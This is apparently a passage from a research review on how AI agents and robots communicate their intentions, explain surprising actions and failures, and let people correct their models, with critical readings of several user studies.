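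An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having the Manager announce its steps to some people by voice and to others in easily visible text. Within each group, some people would work with the current Manager and others with a version that sticks to its choices. If the problem is that the Manager announces a step and then changes it, the voice should weaken people's bond only with the current Manager. If people dislike the voice or want to answer back, it should weaken their bond with both versions.

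### Making a choice last

Fernandes and Sardinha recommend a Manager that commits to a subtask for more than one timestep. In the simplest design, the agent keeps a subtask until it is finished, so "I'll get a dish" would stay true until the agent had one. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this kind of learning, points out the drawback that the agent cannot change course midway. It would keep heading for the dishes even after its partner had picked one up.

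A compromise is to make switching costly. If $Q(o,z)$ is the total reward the agent expects from pursuing subtask $z$, it could drop $z$ for an alternative $z'$ only when

$$Q(o,z') - Q(o,z) > c.$$

With a switching penalty of $c = 1$, an agent that values the dish at 10 and an onion at 10.2 would continue to the dish. If its partner took a dish and the value of fetching another fell to 3, the agent would switch to the onion. Some such penalty may be necessary, because in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), agents learning Atari games without one soon began ending their current subtask at nearly every step.

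The right penalty for switching subtasks is hard to set, because a penalty of 1 has a large effect when subtasks differ in value by 0.2 and almost none when they differ by 50. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) therefore calculates the penalty from the gap in value between the current subtask and the best alternative. Longer commitments may also lower the team's score, since HA² played better when it chose afresh each time. A Manager that sometimes switches for good reasons would still need to tell its partner. The six-second silence prevents this, but the system could exempt corrections from that rule.

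### Forecasting the next three moves

A designer can also predict a partner's actions without changing its policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, did this for Overcooked partners that had no named subtasks to announce. They recorded about 496,000 timesteps in all of each partner playing with a copy of itself and with other agents of varying skill, then trained a separate neural network to predict its behaviour. The network uses the last ten timesteps to predict the partner's next three actions, which the game shows as a trail of arrows and icons on the squares where each action is expected.

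Eighty-seven people took part in three groups. One group saw the trained forecasts, one saw random forecasts and one saw none. Each person played ten 80-second games, one with each of two partners in each of five kitchens. One partner had trained only with itself and tended to ignore what others were doing, while the other had trained with a range of partners and was more cooperative.

The trained forecasts significantly raised scores with both partners in four of the five kitchens. Random forecasts did not help, so the benefit came from the information rather than the arrows on the screen. In the fifth kitchen, one player could fill the pots while the other served the soup, and their paths hardly crossed, so a forecast of the partner's route was of little use.

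With human players, 60% to 87% of the forecast actions were correct, depending on the kitchen and the partner, and accuracy was usually lower than with software players. People who saw the trained forecasts felt better able to predict their partner than people in either of the other groups. Wang and colleagues measured this only by asking them, so the study shows that teams performed better but not that people predicted their partner better. The same people also rated the cooperation as more efficient than people without forecasts did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

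The forecasts may have succeeded where the status messages failed because they showed where the agent would move. Two players cannot occupy the same square, so they need to know each other's routes, and a cook who hears "Excuse me, I want to get a dish" still doesn't know which way round the counter the agent will go. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, the cooperative partner took an upper route to the serving area, while the self-trained one took a lower route where the human was standing. Three arrows show the agent's route at a glance, in the part of the screen where the player is already looking.

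The arrows also leave little time for a forecast to go wrong. At five timesteps a second, three actions last 0.6 seconds, and the display updates continuously. A wrong arrow therefore disappears almost at once, whereas a written announcement could stay on the screen for four seconds. The network was also trained on what the partners went on to do, including their changes of direction, so its forecasts partly account for an unsteady policy, which a report of the Manager's present choice does not. And because the arrows come from a separate predictor, a wrong one is an error in the prediction rather than a failure by the partner to do what it announced.

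These explanations are plausible but untested, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. Wang and colleagues had more than twice as many participants, used different kitchens and partners, and ran the game at half the speed, which gave people more time to use what they saw. Nobody has compared action forecasts with status messages for the same agent.

Like status messages, the arrows give players no rule to apply later. They also can't help two cooks divide the work, which the audio player who wanted to direct the agent considered part of real coordination. Wang and colleagues suggest forecasting the partner's goals as a next step. HA² would be convenient for trying this because its subtasks already have names. Engineers could record how often the agent finishes each subtask after choosing it in a given situation. The system could then say "I'll" when the agent nearly always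 finishes, "I might" when it often does, and nothing when the Manager's choice of subtask is unstable.

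## Robots that explain themselves when an action surprises or fails

The Overcooked agent spoke when its subtask changed or its partner stood in the way, whether or not the partner had expected its next move. A robot could instead speak only when it is about to do something people nearby do not expect. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) designed rules for this in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. In their main example, a user asks a kitchen robot to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the user expects it to fetch the cups first, but it drives to the dishwasher and opens the door.

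### What people want explained

Thirty-three volunteers from academic institutions read about kitchen tasks in which the robot did something odd. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six possible explanations would be.

Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (reported interval 1.9 to 5.6). The fitted curve implies that about 42% of people who were not surprised at all would want an explanation, compared with 89% of people at the middle of the scale. These figures are less certain than the interval suggests, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and the analysis seems to treat them as independent.

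| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The key conditions behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key conditions and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of the robot's intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

The last row is in effect a status explanation, which is of little use to someone who has just seen the action. The ratings measure only what people liked, because nobody had to predict the robot. Wang and colleagues report no statistical tests of the differences between the averages, so the small gap between the top two may be due to chance.

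### Flagging a surprise and choosing what to say

A belief-desire-intention robot has beliefs about the world, goals, and plans it has committed to. A programmer writes its library of plans, each with a triggering event, the conditions under which it applies, and a list of steps, which can call other plans. The library is a written policy, so the software can look up the conditions that led to an action instead of inferring them from a log.

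For each action $a$, the robot keeps a set $\mathcal{N}(a)$ of actions that the user expects to come next. When it adopts a plan with steps $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, it goes through them in pairs and flags $a_{i+1}$ as surprising if

$$a_{i+1} \notin \mathcal{N}(a_i).$$

The robot explains the flagged action just before performing it and adds the action to $\mathcal{N}(a_i)$, so it never explains the same pair of actions twice. If the sets start empty, the robot explains every pair once. A programmer can enter obvious pairs in advance, such as opening a door and going through it, so that the robot doesn't explain them. The robot can also keep separate sets for each user, because the person who asked it to clean the kitchen knows why it is heading there, but a housemate may not.

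The rule compares steps only within one plan, so it cannot flag a plan's first step. If a plan for opening the dishwasher starts with driving to it, the robot would have to compare that step with the user's order or with the last step of the previous plan to flag it.

More seriously, the sets leave out the circumstances. Suppose the warehouse robot explains that it is turning left at the junction because its load is heavy. From then on, a left turn there counts as expected. If it later turns left with a light load because someone has spilled oil on the ramp, it will not explain the turn, although a co-worker who has learned the 40-kilogram rule will be surprised.

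Once the robot flags an action, it collects the conditions of the current plan and every higher-level plan. In the kitchen, storing a cup calls a plan for opening the dishwasher, which applies when the door is closed. The software then looks ahead for the first step that changes one of these conditions. Here that step is opening the door, since driving to the dishwasher changes none of them. The robot can then say, "The dishwasher door is closed, so I am going over to open it."

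This explanation may not satisfy the user, who could know that the door was closed and still expect the robot to fetch the cups first. One of the longer explanations in the survey includes the missing fact that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding anything. The algorithm will include this fact only if the programmer made it a condition of one of the plans. Model reconciliation would search for it, because the robot's route seems wasteful to a user who doesn't know it, but the method needs a model of what the user believes. Wang and colleagues built a prototype for a simulated household but have not yet tested the two algorithms with users.

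### Explaining a long plan in steps

A long plan may contain several surprises, and a robot that explains them all before it starts gives the person a lot to remember. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, had the robot explain in steps while it carried out the plan. For example, a Mars rover could wait until it is about to calibrate its camera to tell its supervisor that it can't take pictures with an uncalibrated camera.

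Giving an explanation in parts is risky because a later fact can make an earlier action look wrong, as when the Fetch robot's user learned about its torso. Zakershahrak and colleagues tried three ways to handle this. In one, the robot chooses each fact so that all its actions so far still make sense. In another, it considers only the next action, on the assumption that a busy person won't reconsider earlier ones.

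Both versions assume that the person has a single best plan in mind. The most permissive version allows for several equally good ones. The robot finds the best plan in the person's model, then the best one that begins with its own actions. If the two are equally good, its behaviour already fits one of the person's best plans, and it gives no explanation.

In the experiment, people supervised a simulated rover while also solving spatial puzzles. The introduction left out several facts, including the rover's storage limits and the need to calibrate its camera. The supervisors then judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable. Two were random actions the researchers had inserted.

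| How the rover explained its plan | Facts in total | Average facts at a time | Actions questioned | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 5 | 5 | 7.3 | 80.4% |
| Split at random | 5 | 1 | 8.8 | 74.6% |
| In steps, keeping past actions consistent | 6 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 85.8% |
| In steps, for the next action only | 5 | 1.25 | 5.3 | 85.2% |
| In steps, allowing any best plan | 3 | 1 | 4.9 | 87.2% |

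People who received explanations in planned steps judged the actions significantly better than those who heard everything at once or in a random split (p < 0.001), and they reported less workload. The three planned versions did not differ significantly. Giving people a fact when it is relevant seems to matter more than the size of each step, which Zakershahrak and colleagues suggest mattered most. The random split also gave people one fact at a time, yet they did worse than those who heard everything at once.

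The researchers kept only the 94 of 150 responses from people who identified the two random actions, so the results cannot show directly whether well-timed explanations make supervisors less alert to real faults. However, the researchers excluded a similar number of people from each group (10 to 12 of 30), so there is no sign that stepwise explanations had this effect.

Explaining an action just before it happens also leaves less time for a teammate who has to plan around the robot. A warehouse worker would want to hear about the robot's left turn before she steps into the side aisle, whereas a supervisor watching a rover can wait until the last moment to hear about its camera.

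### Putting the facts in order

If the robot has to explain everything in advance, it can still choose the order of its explanations. Suppose it first tells the rescue commander that corridor A is blocked. She switches to C, the next fastest, and then to B when she hears that C is blocked too. If she hears about C first, she keeps her plan to use A until the second message and switches only once.

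Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, treat such changes of plan as mental effort. They estimate the effort of updating a person's model from $M$ to $M'$ as

$$\rho(M, M') = \sum_i \theta_i\, \psi_i(M, M').$$

Some of the features $\psi_i$ measure how much the actions or cost of the person's best plan change, and others are specific to the task. The software uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn the weights $\theta_i$ from the orders in which people explain things, then looks for the order with the least total effort.

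In the first experiment, people guided someone out of an earthquake-damaged building by telling them about fires, power cuts and other changes. The order in which the software learned to present these changes matched 23 of 27 human explanations in scenarios it had not trained on. In the second experiment, new participants had to escape from a damaged nuclear plant after hearing which locations were dangerous.

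| Order of the facts | People who found the correct route | Overall workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The reduction in workload was statistically significant, but the evidence that people also found better routes is weaker. Fisher's exact test, calculated for this report, gives a p-value of about 0.25 for the learned order against the random one, and about 0.02 against the order by distance, which only 12 people received. The researchers used 87 of 163 responses and dropped anyone who took more than four minutes, so the results may leave out people slowed down by an awkward order.

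The weights also come from people who gave explanations, and a different order may be easier to follow. A commander who hears about corridor C first might wonder why the robot is mentioning a corridor she didn't plan to use.

### What people work out for themselves

A robot need not explain what people have already worked out by watching it. *EAGER* (Zhang, 2022), which summarizes the project behind both papers, lists people's changing expectations as a further problem for planners.

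*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes a robot that collects valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route, but the robot can't tolerate long corridors near the fire. If it starts with a detour around one, she may guess that it is avoiding heat, and a second detour will then look sensible. Ordinary explicable planning would follow the route she expected at the start, because it assumes her expectations never change. Hanni and Zhang's planner keeps a probability for each model of the robot she might have and updates these probabilities after every action.

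To test the idea, researchers had 60 people watch a taxi choose which four guests to drive to a convention centre. Distant guests paid twice as much as nearby ones. The researchers told participants it was early morning, to suggest light traffic, but traffic was heavy. After each trip, they asked participants what the traffic was like.

| Taxi's schedule | Payoff | What people concluded about the traffic |
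|---|---|---|
| The most profitable | 5.2 | Opinions were mixed |
| The one people expected at first | −2.4 | Light, which was wrong |
| The one that allowed for changing expectations | 4.2 | Heavy, which was right |

People revised their beliefs without any explanation, but the conditions made this easy. They knew that the taxi had traffic information, and they could tell from the repeated question what to think about. Hanni and Zhang used their own model of the observer to calculate whether the schedules looked reasonable, instead of asking people.

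The schedule that revealed the traffic also earned 1 point less than the most profitable one. The robot would probably have given up less by saying "Traffic is heavy." Relying on observation makes more sense when the robot's best action already reveals the reason, or when the person is too far away to hear.

### Helping a robot that has failed

When a robot fails, the person often has to fix something before it can continue, so understanding why it failed may not be enough. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of a robot failing to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. In all six versions of the video, they thought the robot should explain itself. They wanted to know why it had disobeyed when it shook its head without moving its arm, and what it was trying to do when its arm kept moving.

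Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which explanations help people without technical training to find a remedy. Seventy people watched a simulated Fetch robot fail to move objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with one of four kinds of explanation or none. For an object the robot could not see, the explanations went roughly as follows:

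| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object because something was hiding it. |
| Last success and failed action | It scanned the table but could not find the object. |
| Last success, failed action and cause | It scanned the table but could not find the object because something was hiding it. |

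People who heard the cause of a failure identified it significantly better than those who heard only which action had failed (p = 0.014), as expected, since the explanation told them the cause. Choosing a remedy is a better test. Explanations that gave the cause led to better choices of remedy than no explanation (p = 0.007), as did explanations that mentioned the last success (p = 0.006). However, Das and colleagues report no significant advantage of giving the cause over naming only the failed action. The study is good evidence that explanations help people choose a remedy, but weaker evidence about which kind helps most.

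The fullest explanation was especially useful for faults inside the robot, such as a controller error, which people could not see. Compared with no explanation, it improved diagnosis (p = 0.002) and the choice of remedy (p = 0.044).

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation. It learned from failures in the kitchen, and ten versions of it averaged 82% correct descriptions in an office. With the best version, people chose remedies about as well as with hand-written explanations, although the improvement over no explanation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). Groups of 12 to 15 people are also too small to show that the network's explanations are as good as hand-written ones. The network sometimes wrote that an object was too far away when the problem was a controller error, so a helper might waste time moving the object closer while the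 robot stayed stuck.

People may not need the full explanation every time. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) describes an experiment with four rounds of repeated failures, in which some robots always gave the same level of detail and others gave less after the first round. According to *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), a study of 55 people, the level of detail made no difference when the remedy was obvious, but it affected performance and satisfaction when people needed the cause to find the remedy. For complex failures that a detailed explanation could resolve, robots could save time by saying less in later rounds. This somewhat supports the kitchen robot's rule of explaining a pair of actions only once, at least when the same problem recurs.

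After a failure, people also want things other than an explanation. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset about medical robots that fetch items, people made 431 suggestions for what a robot could say to recover. The most common, with 74 mentions, was a clarifying question, such as asking the person to repeat the request. Information about the robot's state, such as saying it was recalibrating, was mentioned 42 times.

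### A wheelchair robot that its user can correct

Das and colleagues' robot had a correct plan, and people only had to remove an obstacle or deal with a fault. A robot can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. If it mistakes an open microwave for a closed one, it won't offer to put anything inside.

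The robot waits for the user to ask why it can't do something, and treats the question as evidence of what they assume. It does not detect disagreements by itself or keep a full model of what the user believes. A language model picks out the action and object in the question and compares them with the robot's records: a database of objects it knows, a list of objects it currently sees, and a list of available and blocked actions. This comparison has five possible results.

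| What the user assumes | Example | What the robot explains |
|---|---|---|
| It knows this kind of object | Grasping a pineapple | It doesn't know what a pineapple is |
| It sees this object | Grasping a purple mug | It hasn't located a purple mug |
| It has this skill | Cutting an apple | Nobody has trained it to cut |
| It can use the skill now | Pouring into a green mug | It must first be holding the bottle |
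| It is unable to act | Grasping an apple | It can grasp the apple after all |

The software first checks for an unknown object, then whether the action is available after all, and then whether the robot can see the object. Finally, it looks for the action among the blocked ones. If it finds the action, the robot reports the missing condition. Otherwise, the robot says it lacks the skill.

The user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If they answer, "But the microwave is open!", the software changes the robot's record of the door and works out which actions are now possible. If the robot has overlooked an object, a vision model looks for it in the camera view and suggests how to move the wheelchair to see it better. If that fails, the software adds the object to the robot's records and prompts the user to guide the arm towards it to establish the object's position. Users can't correct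 the robot this way when it lacks a skill or knowledge of a kind of object, because adding either usually takes an expert.

The researchers demonstrated the system on the real robot. They gave the commands themselves, and the system answered all their questions correctly. They also tested it three times on each of 40 recorded situations, using a simulated copy of the robot.

| Task | Correct answers |
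|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot had not located an object | 100% |
| Explaining a missing condition | 79% |
| Suggesting how to move to see an object | 78% |

A model given only the camera image and a general description of the robot did considerably worse on all three tasks. This makes sense, since a photograph of an open microwave doesn't show that the robot has registered it as closed. Many of the errors came from the robot's vocabulary. Its records listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on missing conditions from 79% to 92%.

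One of the researchers and a language model each marked the answers, and the percentages are averages of their marks. Their marks agreed closely, but the model had also written the answers, so it was not a very independent check. No wheelchair users took part, so it is still unknown whether people understand the explanations or recover faster with them. Besch and colleagues propose a user study as the next step.

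The tests also did not measure what happens when the user is wrong. If the microwave is closed and the user insists that it is open, the software will overwrite a correct record, and the arm may push a mug into the door. Trusting the user is reasonable when they can see the kitchen, but riskier when a commander is correcting a robot from outside a building. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes exchanging facts in both directions. Its planned evaluation is limited to cases where each side's information is correct but incomplete, so neither side has to decide whom to believe.

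### When the robot has learned the wrong goal

A robot may also see everything correctly but act badly because its reward function is wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee by guiding its arm. The person keeps the cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances, because it is hard to attend to everything at once. The robot then carries the cup too close to the laptop, although the person rightly expects it to keep away.

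In this system, the robot tells the person teaching it what it is uncertain about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The person then changes the robot's reward function by giving those demonstrations.

To find the gap, the software measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup is always upright, the teacher was probably controlling its angle. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the teacher may not care about it or may not have been paying attention. The method represents the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

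$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\tau)\right),$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the teacher values it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, $\theta_i$ has no effect on the demonstrations, so the robot cannot learn its value from them. The robot has to ask.

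Before asking, the software compares the variation with that expected from simulated teachers who did or did not control each feature. A language model also removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to a fork. In simulation, the robot learned faster when the software asked about the gaps it had found than when it asked about random features.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug while staying away from laptops and people. In each task, the robot had failed to learn one of these goals. Each person responded to all three of the robot's ways of asking for new demonstrations.

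| How the robot asked | Change in reward after three new demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Without comment | −0.018 |
| After showing its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| After naming the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature worked significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). The gain was small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best test paths, but the other two methods made the robot slightly worse. People who watched the robot's current behaviour often misjudged which goal it had failed to learn, while those who heard the explanation usually focused on the right one.

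Better demonstrations account for only part of the result. When the robot names the laptop, it can assume that the new demonstrations are about the laptop and give that feature more weight when it learns from them. A robot that asks for demonstrations without an explanation has no good reason to make that assumption. Without the extra weight, the demonstrations people gave after an explanation also made the robot worse (−0.017). With the same weighting for all three methods, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation therefore helped largely by giving the robot a way to interpret the new demonstrations.

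In this experiment the explanation always named the right feature, which a robot might not manage by itself. The wording was also ambiguous. When the robot expressed uncertainty about the laptop, some people kept the arm as far away as possible, while others brought it closer to show a safe working distance. The robot could have avoided this by asking whether it should stay further away. People did not find the explanations significantly less demanding. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the robot's own demonstration, and two preferred the request without comment.

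Explaining the robot's policy to the teacher would not have fixed the problem here. If the robot had said that it ignored laptops, the teacher could have predicted its path, but the robot would still have carried the coffee too close to the laptop. Similarly, suppose someone fitted the warehouse ramp with side rails that made it safe for heavy loads. A co-worker who then expected the robot to go straight up the ramp would be wrong about its policy but right about the best route, and the useful response would be to change the 40-kilogram rule.
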